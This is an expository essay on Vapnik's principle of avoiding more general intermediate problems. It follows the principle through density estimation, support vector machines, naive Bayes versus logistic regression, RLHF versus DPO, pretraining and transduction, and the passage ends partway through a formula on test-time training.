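# Vapnik's principle: never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step

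## What Vapnik wrote, and his example of separating two classes

Vapnik's principle in statistics and machine learning is that, when information is limited, one should solve the problem at hand directly, without first solving a more general one. Vladimir Vapnik, who proposed it, laid the foundations of statistical learning theory with Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1960s. That theory deals with how well a rule fitted to a limited number of examples will do on new ones. Classical statisticians would estimate the whole probability distribution behind their data, then derive from it the one answer they wanted. Vapnik thought this was usually a poor approach when there were few data.

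*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) describes learning from examples in terms of a source of random inputs, a supervisor who gives each input its output, and a machine that holds a set of candidate rules. In reading handwritten digits, for example, an input is a list of numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel, and the output, or label, is the digit the writer meant. The machine receives a limited number of labelled inputs and has to pick the candidate rule that will do best on new ones. If there are only two possible labels, the best rule is the one with the lowest probability of error on a new input. Vapnik calls this probability the risk.

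Nobody can calculate the risk, since it depends on an unknown distribution. But one can count each rule's errors on the examples, and the obvious method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest. This works well enough if the set of rules is small relative to the number of examples, but if the set is very rich, some rule in it will fit the examples by luck and then fail on new inputs. Statisticians call this overfitting.

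In this example, the target problem, the one somebody wants solved, is finding a good labelling rule. Density estimation, which means estimating from data how probable every possible observation is, would be an intermediate problem, because its solution gives a labelling rule along with much other information.

### The wording and its dates

The best-known statement of the principle is in section 1.9 of Vapnik's *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (2000; first edition 1995). Vapnik advises anyone solving a given problem to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". In the section's heading, he presents this as a principle for problems with a restricted amount of information. The sentence itself omits that condition, so it is easy to lose when people quote the sentence alone. Vapnik calls the principle obvious but not easy to follow.

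Later restatements often restore the condition that data is limited. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) begins its paraphrase of the maxim with the case of a limited data set. It justifies the maxim by the risk of overfitting, since a general model is more complex than a model of the one quantity of interest and so is more likely to fit accidents of a small sample. Cherkassky (2007), in a tutorial on learning methods, calls the maxim the "Keep-It-Direct Principle", dates it to 1995, and explains "more general" as "harder". The tutorial also makes the advice stricter by replacing Vapnik's "try to avoid" with "never".

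In another popular version, one should not solve a more general problem when solving "a problem of interest", and should seek only the answer really needed. *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning* (2024), a machine learning paper, quotes this version with the date 1982. That date is doubtful, because it belongs to the English text of Vapnik's *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, and the slogan most likely comes from the afterword added in the 2006 reissue.

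The 1982 text does, however, contain the reasoning. Vapnik argues there that estimating a density is in general a more complex problem than finding a rule with low risk, so it is generally unreasonable to estimate the density first. He also allows an exception that the short versions omit. Estimating the density first can make sense for someone who already knows a lot about it.

### Why estimating a density is hard

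If we knew the density of the inputs in each of two classes, and how common each class is, we could derive the best possible labelling rule, which gives each input the label of the class that is more probable at that point. Vapnik describes density estimation as a universal problem of statistics because we could use the same densities to answer many other questions, but the problem is ill-posed.

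The term goes back to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. A problem is well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and the solution is stable, meaning that a small change in the data produces only a small change in the solution. Otherwise the problem is ill-posed. Density estimation is ill-posed because its solution is not stable.

The one-dimensional case shows why. Let F(x) be the probability that an observation is at most x. F is easy to estimate well by taking, for each x, the fraction of the observations that are at most x. By the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem, the largest gap between this estimate and the true F shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. But the density is the slope of F, and taking slopes magnifies small errors. Suppose an estimate of F is off by 0.001 × sin(1000x). The estimate is never wrong by more than 0.001, but its slope is off by cos(1000x), so the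 estimated density is wrong by as much as 1 in places. For observations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true density is 1 throughout, so that is an error of 100 percent.

Statisticians stabilise ill-posed problems by regularization, which roughly means preferring smooth answers. Some estimators, such as Parzen's windows (a small bump on every observation, all added together), also converge to the true density as the sample grows, for a very wide class of densities. Vapnik's complaint is that in experiments with limited samples, these estimators showed no great advantage over the older techniques they were meant to replace.

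In the 1982 text, Vapnik makes an exception for cases where one knows the form of the density beforehand and has only a finite number of parameters to estimate. The problem may then even become well posed. He adds a caution, which seems to me the more durable part of the argument.

A guarantee for the indirect route requires a narrow class of candidate densities that contains the true one, and nobody can be sure that it does. The direct route has a guarantee that holds whatever the density is, as long as the set of rules is narrow. However, this guarantee is only that the chosen rule will perform nearly as well as the best one in the set, which can still be poor if the set is badly chosen.

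### Two normal distributions in 256 dimensions

Vapnik's example uses the case most favourable to the indirect route, in which the form of the densities is known. Inputs are lists of n numbers, and in each of two classes they follow a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to n dimensions. Such a distribution is completely determined by its mean μ, a list of n numbers, and its covariance matrix Σ, an n × n table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together.

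The indirect route is to estimate both means and both matrices and put them into a formula. For each class i the formula uses a squared distance from the input x to the class mean,

d_i(x) = (x − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − μ_i),

which measures distance relative to the spread of that class. The rule assigns x to the first class if d_2(x) − d_1(x) exceeds a threshold, which depends on the two matrices and on how common the classes are. Since the distances are quadratic in x, so is the boundary between the classes.

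Later in the same book, Vapnik treats a digit-reading problem with dimension n = 256. At that dimension, each mean has 256 entries. Each covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has 256 × 257 / 2 = 32,896 distinct entries. For two classes this comes to n(n + 3) = 66,304 numbers to estimate. The resulting quadratic rule has only half as many coefficients, n(n + 3)/2 = 33,152, plus a threshold, because the two inverse matrices enter it only through their difference.

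The count understates the difficulty, because the formula needs the inverses of the covariance matrices, and inverting a matrix turns a small variance into a large weight. Suppose the inputs of a class have a true variance of 0.01 in some direction, but the estimate is 0.001. The error is tiny, but it raises the weight on that direction from 100 to 1,000, so trivial differences along it count as strong evidence. With too few examples, the inverse does not exist. A matrix estimated from 200 examples of a class, for instance, has zero variance in at least 57 of the 256 directions. Vapnik concludes that the number of observations needed is unpredictably large, since it depends on the true matrices, and that the general quadratic rule seldom succeeds in practice in high dimensions.

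If the two covariance matrices are equal, the quadratic terms cancel and the boundary is linear, with 256 coefficients and a threshold. Practitioners commonly use a linear rule even when they know the best rule is quadratic. The statistician Ronald Fisher had already recommended a linear rule for unequal matrices.

| Route, for n = 256 | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Two normal densities, separate covariance matrices | 66,304 |
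| Two normal densities, one shared covariance matrix | 33,408 |
| Quadratic rule, fitted directly | 33,152 and a threshold |
| Linear rule, fitted directly | 256 and a threshold |

The example mixes two remedies. One is to go direct, and the other is to choose from a smaller set of rules. Going direct while keeping the quadratic rule halves the count. Moving from quadratic to linear rules then divides it by 129. On these figures nearly all of the saving comes from the smaller set, and a smaller set is open to the indirect method as well, as the second row of the table shows: with a shared matrix it also ends in a linear rule. (Naive Bayes and logistic regression, which reach linear rules by the two different routes, make a cleaner comparison.)

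Vapnik had argued in 1982 for choosing from a smaller set of rules when working from estimated densities. If the estimates are poor, a rule from a narrow set can have a better guarantee than one from a wide set, even though the wide set contains the ideal rule. This is a good argument for using a smaller set, but it does not by itself favour finding the rule directly over estimating densities first.

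### Support vector machines

The number of coefficients is only a rough guide to how many examples a method needs, as Vapnik's most famous invention, the support vector machine, shows. Vapnik reports using it to solve a recognition problem in 256 dimensions with polynomials of degree up to 7. A general degree-7 polynomial in 256 variables has about 16 trillion coefficients, so nobody could fit one if the number of examples had to grow with the number of coefficients.

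The method was the support vector machine. It treats every product of up to seven of the input numbers as a coordinate of its own, so that each input becomes a point in an enormous space, and a polynomial boundary in the original space becomes a flat one, a hyperplane, in the new space. The algorithm never has to write these coordinates out, because it needs only the inner products between pairs of points, and a short formula gives those. Among the hyperplanes that separate the two classes, it picks the one with the largest margin, that is, the one that stays furthest from the nearest examples on either side. (A modified version tolerates some errors.)

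The margin matters because it limits what Vapnik calls capacity. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that a set of rules can split into two groups in every possible way. A set of rules with high capacity can fit almost any labelling of a small sample, so a good fit is little evidence that the rule will work on new inputs. For unrestricted hyperplanes in n dimensions, the VC dimension is n + 1. If all the points lie in a sphere of radius R and the hyperplanes must stay at least Δ away from them, Vapnik bounds the VC dimension by the smaller of n + 1 and R²/Δ² + 1. With a radius of 1 and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 101 whether the space has 256 dimensions or 16 trillion.

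Vapnik attributes the success with the polynomials to avoiding unnecessarily general problems. This is partly right, since a support vector machine estimates no densities. But solving the problem directly would not have been enough, because choosing the degree-7 polynomial with the fewest errors on the examples is also direct and gives no protection against overfitting. The result is evidence for combining directness with control of capacity, and it is hard to tell from this case how much each contributed.

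### What the argument establishes

Part of Vapnik's argument is sound and does not depend on normal distributions or on any particular machine. One problem is more general than another if a solution to the first yields a solution to the second without further data. Density estimation is more general than classification in this sense, because a good density estimate guarantees a good classification rule. Vapnik's 1982 text gives a short derivation of the bound. If the absolute difference between the estimated and true densities, summed over all possible observations, is ε, then the rule that looks best under the estimate has a probability of error at most 2ε above that of the best rule available.

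Someone who knows the best boundary between two classes exactly may still know very little about their densities. Suppose the classes are equally common and have bell curves of the same width, centred at −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0, and it would still be at 0 if the centres were at −5 and +5.

Vapnik points out that choosing a rule by counting errors on the examples amounts to using a density estimate made of very thin spikes, one on each example. The total difference between this estimate and the true density is close to 2, the largest possible value. Yet the rule that does best on the estimate can be nearly optimal, provided the set of rules is narrow enough.

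It follows that the target problem cannot need more data than the general one, if both start from the same assumptions and "solving" the general problem means solving it accurately enough to settle the target. It may need far less. There can be a range of sample sizes in which the data suffice for a good rule and do not suffice for a good density, and this is the situation that the principle is for. (Vapnik applies the same reasoning to the rule itself, which is more general than the labels of a few given cases; predicting only those labels is known as transduction.)

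But this compares the least data that any method would need for each problem, not the data that two practical methods would need. The inequality holds because solving the general problem first is one way to solve the target problem, so it is hardly a reason to avoid doing so. A given direct method may use its examples poorly, while a given indirect method may rely on an assumption about the densities that is true, or true enough, and that the direct method doesn't use. We can't tell from the core argument which of the two does better with a hundred examples, or with a million.

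*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* agrees that Vapnik's maxim is the surest way to find one specific relationship, but objects to the attitude behind it, which treats every other aspect of the data as unimportant or out of reach. On this view, a researcher who wants to detect faces can benefit from learning the shapes of eyebrows and nostrils, even though those shapes aren't the goal.

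## Learning a rule directly or through an intermediate model

A discriminative method learns the rule from inputs to labels directly. A generative method first models how the inputs of each class are distributed, then derives the rule from that model. Vapnik's principle favours discriminative methods when data are limited. Ng and Jordan (2001) tested this advice in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. They quote the principle from Vapnik's 1998 book *Statistical Learning Theory*, in the strict version with "never", as one reason most researchers at the time preferred discriminative methods.

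Unlike Vapnik's own example, their test changes only the route, since both of the methods they compare end in a linear rule.

### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Take a spam filter that records, for each of n words, whether an email contains it. Naive Bayes, the generative method, works out from the training emails how common spam is, what fraction of spam contains each word, and what fraction of legitimate mail does. It then treats the words as independent of each other within each class, which is the naive part, since an email with "bank" in it is more likely to have "account" in it too. The score of a new email x is

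log [p(spam) / p(legitimate)] + Σ_i log [p(x_i | spam) / p(x_i | legitimate)],

and the filter marks the email as spam if the score is positive. Each word adds one fixed amount if it is present and another if it is absent, so the rule is linear.

Logistic regression also adds up a constant and a weight for each word, but it does not model how common the words are. It sets the probability of spam to 1/(1 + exp(−β·x − θ)) and adjusts the weights β and the constant θ to fit these probabilities to the labels. If "bank" and "account" usually occur together, logistic regression can split the weight between them, whereas naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice.

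With unlimited data, learning a rule directly does at least as well as learning it through an intermediate model. In the version that Ng and Jordan analyse, logistic regression converges on the linear rule with the lowest error. Naive Bayes also converges on a linear rule, so its error cannot be lower.

Naive Bayes can converge with fewer examples than logistic regression. Ng and Jordan use Vapnik's own theory to analyze logistic regression. Linear rules in n dimensions have a VC dimension of about n, so the number of examples logistic regression needs to get close to its best error grows in proportion to n. Naive Bayes can get close to its own best error, which may be higher, with a number of examples that grows only as log n.

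The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates 2n separate fractions, each by counting. After m examples of a class, the chance that a given fraction is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²m). Because this limit falls exponentially with m, a few more examples are enough to handle many more words. For 95 percent confidence that every fraction is within 0.1 of the truth, 450 examples of each class are enough for 100 words, and 680 are enough for 10,000. The same increase in words would raise the bound for logistic regression a hundredfold.

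Accurate fractions do not guarantee an accurate rule, because n small errors can add up in the score. These errors do little harm if the true score is usually far from zero, at a distance proportional to n. For this, a fixed share of the features must carry information about the class, however many features there are. The argument would fail for a spam filter with 10,000 words if only five of them had anything to do with spam. The features within a class must also not be too strongly correlated, and the proof excludes features that are almost always or almost never present in a class. The result does not require full independence, but independence makes the guarantee much stronger.

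### Which method wins with few examples

These results suggest that naive Bayes will often do better on small training sets and that logistic regression will overtake it on larger ones. Ng and Jordan looked for this crossover in 15 public datasets, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones, and averaged their results over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. They found the predictions "borne out surprisingly well". On a few datasets, most of them small, logistic regression never caught up.

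In these experiments, learning through an intermediate model works better than learning the rule directly when data are scarcest, and worse when data are plentiful. This fits poorly with Vapnik's principle, which is meant for limited data.

The success of naive Bayes does not refute the core argument, because naive Bayes doesn't really solve the general problem. If the words are correlated, its estimate of how emails are distributed stays wrong however many emails it has. It solves a crude substitute that needs little data, and the result is often good enough to classify an email correctly.

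So the advantage in learning speed comes more from the independence assumption than from learning an intermediate model. Ng and Jordan point out that a generative method with a full covariance matrix, as in Vapnik's example of two normal distributions, cannot learn much faster than logistic regression, because the estimated matrix has no inverse until the number of examples is roughly proportional to n, the number of features.

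### Corrections, and tests with modern networks

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, repeated the experiments and found the crossover in all eight continuous datasets but in only three of the seven discrete ones. They also questioned comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression, since naive Bayes assumes that features are independent within each class and logistic regression doesn't. When they replaced naive Bayes with a generative method that uses a full shared covariance matrix, the crossover appeared in six of the eight continuous datasets.

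In Xue and Titterington's simulations, the generative methods did best at every training size when the data fitted those methods' assumptions. With strongly skewed data, logistic regression generally did better, and there was no convincing sign that the generative methods learned faster. The researchers conclude that there is no general criterion for choosing between the two approaches, and that the choice depends on how much one trusts the model of the data.

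That seems right, but their results provide little evidence about very small samples with many features. The simulated data had only two features, so a difference between log n and n would be hard to see. Their plots for the real datasets leave out the smallest training sets, because they start where there are more examples than features.

Ng and Jordan's proof was also weak because it assumed that logistic regression minimises the number of training errors, whereas in practice it minimises a smoother measure of fit. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, proved the log n and n results for this smoother measure and for any fixed number of classes. They then tried both methods on features from seven pretrained image networks, using two standard sets of small photographs. Naive Bayes approached its own best error faster in all 14 comparisons.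 The crossover appeared in only half of them, since a method can approach its best error quickly and still never be ahead if that error is high.

In *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), Kasa, Gupta and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on nine text datasets. They did 2,835 training runs, with training sets ranging from 128 examples to the full data. Their discriminative method was an encoder, which reads a text and outputs a label. One generative method, the autoregressive model, learns to predict a text word by word given its label, then chooses the label under which a new text is most probable. Another, the diffusion model, learns to restore blanked-out words in a text. They also trained a third kind of model, which predicts masked words.

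| Network size | Few labelled examples | All labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All methods close to chance | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion best | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
| 12 layers | Autoregressive and diffusion ahead of encoder | Masked-word prediction best |

The old pattern still holds in the larger networks, at least between the encoder and the fully generative methods, but not in the smallest. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes a way to train ordinary classifiers on a generative principle, cites the earlier literature as showing that scarce labels favour generative methods. The one-layer results suggest that the network must also be large enough to model the inputs at all.

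A generative method can also help when there are plenty of examples but few in which a misleading feature is absent. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used benchmarks in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the label. In one, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A discriminative classifier can label most of the training pictures correctly from the background alone, while a generative one has to model the bird as well. On the group of pictures where each method did worst, the generative classifier was right 79.4 percent of the time, and the best of four discriminative methods was right 32.9 percent of the time.

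The other gains were smaller. On a benchmark of online comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.1 to 61.4 percent, and accuracy on ordinary test data was 79.8 percent, compared with 90.6 percent for standard discriminative training. The image comparisons used different network designs for the two approaches, so they isolate the effect of using an intermediate model less cleanly than the comparison of naive Bayes with logistic regression does.

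### Reward models and direct preference optimization

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train a model on human preferences. They show people a prompt x with two responses and ask which is better. They want to learn a policy π(y|x), the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores any response, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model.

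Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the step that makes this possible. RLHF usually assumes that a person prefers response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The second stage maximises the average reward, minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model π_ref. This problem has an exact solution,

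π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which is far too many to compute. But rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. What remains is

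P(y_w preferred) = σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]),

and DPO adjusts the policy until this formula fits the recorded choices. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred response ten times as probable as it was and the rejected one a tenth as probable. The formula then gives a 61 percent chance that a person would choose the first. Liu and colleagues credit DPO with lower computing costs and more stable training, but Vapnik's principle is about saving data.

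The equations also show that a reward model is hardly more general than a policy. A reward function determines the best policy, and that policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot reveal that constant. Densities, by contrast, are much more general than boundaries, because many different densities give the same boundary.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares how much data RLHF and DPO need in a simplified setting, where the reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features and the policy has d_P parameters. With n comparisons, the shortfall due to limited data is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. A small β increases DPO's shortfall, while a large β holds the policy too close to the original model. The best compromise gives a shortfall of order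 √(d_P/n). If the reward had 100 parameters and the policy 10,000, DPO would therefore need about 100 times as many comparisons as RLHF for a similar guarantee, ignoring constants.

This assumes that the reward model can represent what people want. If it can't, RLHF keeps an error that no amount of data removes, whereas DPO can reduce its error by adjusting β as the data grow. As with naive Bayes, the intermediate model helps less and its mistakes matter more as the amount of data increases.

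### Why the two-stage route can still win

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine why the two-stage route has produced the strongest results, even though a reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what is in the comparisons. They prove that both routes arrive at the same policy if every reward model corresponds to exactly one policy and the optimisation is perfect.

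They then trained language models to summarise posts, keeping the two routes as similar as they could. Both started from the same model and used the same comparisons and DPO training procedure. For the two-stage route, they sampled 25 summaries for each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the summaries from the two-stage route. Applying the same steps to a model already trained with DPO also improved it, without any new human judgements.

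Swamy and colleagues examine several explanations and find evidence that most of them are not the full explanation. For example, nearly tripling the amount of training data labelled by the reward model made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. The best-supported explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the language model identified good summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better.

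If the rule for judging answers is simple, a simple reward model can learn it from few comparisons. The second stage then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. This explanation predicts no such advantage where checking an answer is as hard as producing it.

This fits the core argument for Vapnik's principle better than the maxim. If the comparisons are enough to learn the reward, they are also enough to learn the policy, because the policy can be learned through the reward. The direct method makes worse use of them. Cherkassky's reading of "more general" as "harder" is also unsafe, since the intermediate problem seems to be the easier one here.

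Swamy and colleagues cite Vapnik and Chervonenkis for the theory of how many examples it takes to learn a rule, not for the maxim. Neither they nor Nika and colleagues present their work as a test of the maxim.

### Pretraining and Burfoot's objection

Pretraining is the biggest intermediate step in current practice. Developers train a model to predict text in general and then adapt it to particular tasks, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Taken literally, Vapnik's principle forbids this, because estimating the probability of every possible text must be a far more general problem than deciding whether a reviewer liked a film.

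Daniel Burfoot argued for something similar in 2011, before it became standard for language models. His *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* proposes that researchers judge their theories by how well they losslessly compress large databases of images or text. Compressing text well amounts to predicting it well, because an ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a word that the model gave probability p. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

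Burfoot objects to the attitude behind Vapnik's maxim because he sees learning as a setting where data arrive in a vast stream but supervision, such as labels, is scarce. If he is right, a learner that uses only the labelled data wastes most of the available data.

A defender of Vapnik can reply that the principle is meant for limited data, which is not the situation in pretraining. The core argument compares two ways of using the same sample, but pretraining addresses the general problem with a separate, enormous sample. The direct route cannot use that sample because nobody has labelled it for the task.

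One of the seven pretrained networks that Zheng and colleagues used, ResNet-50, has about 25 million weights and turns a picture into 2,048 numbers. They kept those weights fixed and fitted only a linear rule on top, with 2,048 weights and a threshold for each class, so they used the labelled photographs to fit thousands of numbers instead of millions. Several of the seven networks had learned their features from unlabelled pictures.

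But extra data may not be the whole explanation. Kasa and colleagues used no additional text. They trained a model to fill in hidden words, which made up 15 percent of the training texts, and at test time it predicts the label as one more missing word. The encoder did better in one-layer networks, but in 12-layer networks with all the labelled examples, the masked-word model did better on all nine datasets, though it took roughly twice as long to train.

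Even without extra documents, a labelled dataset contains far more text than labels. One of the nine datasets has 25,000 film reviews with one label each. The reviews average 314 tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes about 7.8 million tokens in total. Vapnik's condition of limited information is therefore ambiguous here, because the same reviews can be too few for learning the labels directly but plentiful for learning about their language.

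## Predicting only the cases in hand: transduction and test-time training

If only certain cases need labels, Vapnik's principle counts against learning a general rule. Suppose a hospital has to classify 200 patients. Induction, the usual approach, infers a rule from examples and then applies it to the 200 patients, but the rule covers every possible patient, which is more than the hospital needs. Transduction infers only the 200 labels.

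In a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*, edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), Vapnik places the origin of transduction in the mid-1970s, though many accounts date it to the 1990s. In 1977, Vapnik and Sterin published an application that used records from one clinic to classify patients from another. Vapnik reports that transduction significantly improved the results.

Vapnik also describes an even narrower task called selective inference. A laboratory that can test only 20 of 1,000 candidate drugs needs to find 20 that are likely to work, not label all 1,000. Vapnik considers this easier than transduction because the hardest cases to classify lie near the boundary between the classes, and the laboratory can skip them.

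### Counting labellings instead of rules

Suppose each case is a number, and each candidate rule labels a number positive if it exceeds some threshold. If the training and test cases together are 0, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10, every threshold between 4 and 6 gives them the same labels. Vapnik calls a group of rules that label all the cases the same way an equivalence class. A threshold can fall in any of the five gaps between the six numbers, below all of them or above all of them, so the infinitely many possible thresholds produce only seven different labellings. In general, N distinct numbers allow N + 1 labellings.

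Now suppose we know that 0 is negative and 10 is positive. Five labellings remain. A learner that sees only these two examples would naturally put the threshold halfway, at 5, and label 6 positive. A learner that also sees the test cases can put the threshold in the widest gap, between 6 and 9, and label 6 negative. The second answer is better if the classes tend to form clusters with empty space between them. Otherwise there is no particular reason to prefer it.

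Vapnik describes transduction as giving up generality to gain accuracy. The argument for the gain starts from a bound on the number of errors. Take ℓ labelled cases and ℓ test cases, divided at random, and let K be the number of labellings under consideration. With probability at least 1 − η, every one of those labellings satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln K − ln η)/ℓ).

With 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases, thresholds allow K = 2,001 labellings. At 95 percent confidence, the test error is at most 10.3 percentage points above the training error. If every labelling of the 2,000 cases were allowed, K would be 2^2000 and the bound would exceed 100 percent, so a good fit to the training cases would not guarantee a low test error.

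The VC-dimension bound for induction in Vapnik's chapter gives 10.8 points for the same thresholds. Counting labellings barely helps here because thresholds allow N + 1 labellings wherever the points lie. Vapnik expects the main advantage to come from ranking the labellings after seeing the cases but before seeing the training labels. If the learner considers only the ten labellings with the widest gaps, the bound falls to 7.3 points, but it is useful only if one of those ten fits the training labels well. Ranking by gaps assumes that the positions of the cases reveal something about their labels.

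### Transductive support vector machines

This bet is plausible for text. In *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines* (1999), Joachims applied it to sorting documents by topic, where labels are often scarce. He notes in *Transductive Text Classification* (2002) that even patient users would be unlikely to be satisfied with a news filter that needed a hundred days of training data.

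An ordinary support vector machine maximises the margin around the labelled examples alone. The transductive version also tries out labels for the test documents, looking for the labelling that allows the largest margin around all the documents. This is like looking for the widest gap between points on a line, but in many dimensions.

Joachims illustrates this with six documents, two of them labelled, whose vocabulary includes physics words ("nuclear", "physics", "atom") and cooking words ("parsley", "basil", "salt"). One test document shares no informative words with the labelled physics document, so the labelled examples alone give no reason to group them. But words that occur together in the test documents link the two. Linear rules could produce all 16 labellings of the four test documents. The labelling with the largest margin separates the two topics.

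Joachims's main experiment used Reuters news stories and their ten most frequent topics. The training sets ranged from 17 to 9,603 stories, and the test set had 3,299. For each topic, a method flagged exactly as many test stories as were really on that topic, and its score was the percentage of those on-topic stories it found. The transductive method had its largest advantage over an ordinary support vector machine and naive Bayes when the training set was smallest. The ordinary machine's score approached the transductive method's as the number of labeled stories increased.

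Joachims also kept the training set at 17 stories and varied the test set from 206 stories to 3,299. The advantage of transduction grew with the test set, then began to level off. If the benefit came from solving a narrower problem, as Vapnik argued, a larger test set should have reduced it, because labelling 3,299 stories is a less specific problem than labelling 206. It seems more likely that the extra stories helped because they contained information about which words occur together.

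In a closing chapter, Chapelle and colleagues present a fictional discussion based on real ones with Vapnik and others. One speaker denies that the transductive support vector machine is transductive. It produces a hyperplane that could label any document, so on this view it is an inductive method that happens to use unlabelled data, which researchers call semi-supervised learning. The speaker who defends transduction concedes that this may be right, but regards transduction and semi-supervised learning as separate ideas.

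Later results with the method were mixed. It almost halved the error in one test on newsgroup articles with 16 training examples, and it did well at recognising promoter sequences in genes. But it did significantly worse than an ordinary support vector machine at predicting what proteins do. Joachims suggests that preferring large margins may be wrong for some problems. Finding the best labelling is also difficult, since 3,299 test documents have 2^3299 possible labellings and an approximate search may miss the best one.

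### Whether the narrower problem needs less data

According to the core argument for Vapnik's principle, transduction cannot need more data than induction, because any general rule also labels the test cases. But it may need about as much.

*Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz, 2016) gives a lower bound on the worst-case error of any transductive method. It assumes that at least one of the candidate rules makes no errors, and that there are at least as many test cases as labelled ones. With m labelled cases and a set of candidate rules of VC dimension d, every transductive method has an average error of at least (d − 1)/(16m) on some problem. For linear rules in 256 dimensions, d is 257, so the bound is 1.6 percent with 1,000 labelled cases. The worst-case error falls in proportion to d/m, as it does for induction.

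Their proof takes d points that the rules can label in every possible way and labels them by coin toss. Some of these points appear only in the test set. The learner is given their positions, but these are unrelated to the labels, so it can only guess. When all the cases are drawn independently from the same source, a method Hanneke published in 2015 comes within a constant factor of the best possible result without looking at the test cases.

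The result does not contradict the Reuters experiment, because the positions of news stories carry information about their topics. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz conclude that unlabelled cases do not help significantly without some assumption connecting the inputs to their labels. Their comparison also ignores constant factors, so it does not rule out a method that needs half as many labels, which could be very useful.

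It is doubtful that transduction is more specific than induction when there is only one test case. In the discussion in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, one speaker points out that running a transductive method on every possible input and recording its answers would produce a general rule. The defender of transduction replies that this fails with several test cases. The answer for one patient may then depend on which other patients are in the same batch, so a fixed rule that considers each patient separately can't reproduce it.

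Recent theory mostly deals with predicting a single case. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) describes a model in which an adversary chooses the data and the learner makes one prediction. It argues that theorists lose little by studying this model instead of ordinary learning, and notes that several papers build ordinary learning methods from transductive ones. This agrees with the speaker's argument, though the paper adds that Vapnik's idea of transduction is much broader than this model.

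When an adversary chooses the test cases, knowing them in advance can greatly reduce a learner's mistakes. Suppose a learner has to label 1,000 numbers one at a time according to an unknown threshold, and hears the right answer after each guess. If the adversary picks each number after seeing the previous guess, it can always pick one from the range where the threshold might still be and then declare the guess wrong, so the learner can make 1,000 mistakes. If the learner knows the 1,000 numbers in advance, only 1,001 labellings are possible. It can guess the label that most of the remaining labellings give the next number. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining labellings, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes.

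*A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) studies this kind of problem. For some sets of rules, a learner can limit its mistakes to a fixed number even without knowing the sequence of cases, and knowing it in advance helps less. The paper describes an earlier result in which knowing the sequence reduced the number of mistakes by a factor of 3/2 for one family of such sets.

### From local learning to test-time training

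Bottou and Vapnik applied a related idea to neural networks in 1992. To classify an image, their method found the training images that were most similar pixel by pixel and trained the network further on those. This is a form of local learning, which fits a temporary rule to the neighbourhood of one test case. Strictly, the method is still inductive, because it has a definite answer for every possible input, even though nobody writes the whole rule down. The defender of transduction in the 2006 discussion admits that it is inductive.

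Test-time training does much the same with language models. Before answering a question, the model briefly trains on examples related to it. Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, trained a model on 50 texts for each prompt, with one training step per text. They chose the texts from the Pile, a public collection of 210 million training sequences. Data are plentiful here, but time is limited because every training step delays the user's answer.

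The 50 texts most similar to the prompt, its nearest neighbours, are the obvious choice, but they may all contain the same information. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks how old Michael Jordan is and how many children he has. The two nearest texts give his age and date of birth, but a better pair would give his age and number of children.

Their method, SIFT, chooses texts that reduce an estimate of the model's uncertainty about the response. A separate model turns each text into a list of 1,024 numbers, scaled so that a text's similarity to itself is 1. For a prompt x* and a set X of chosen texts, the uncertainty is

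σ²_X(x*) = 1 − k_Xᵀ (K_X + λI)⁻¹ k_X,

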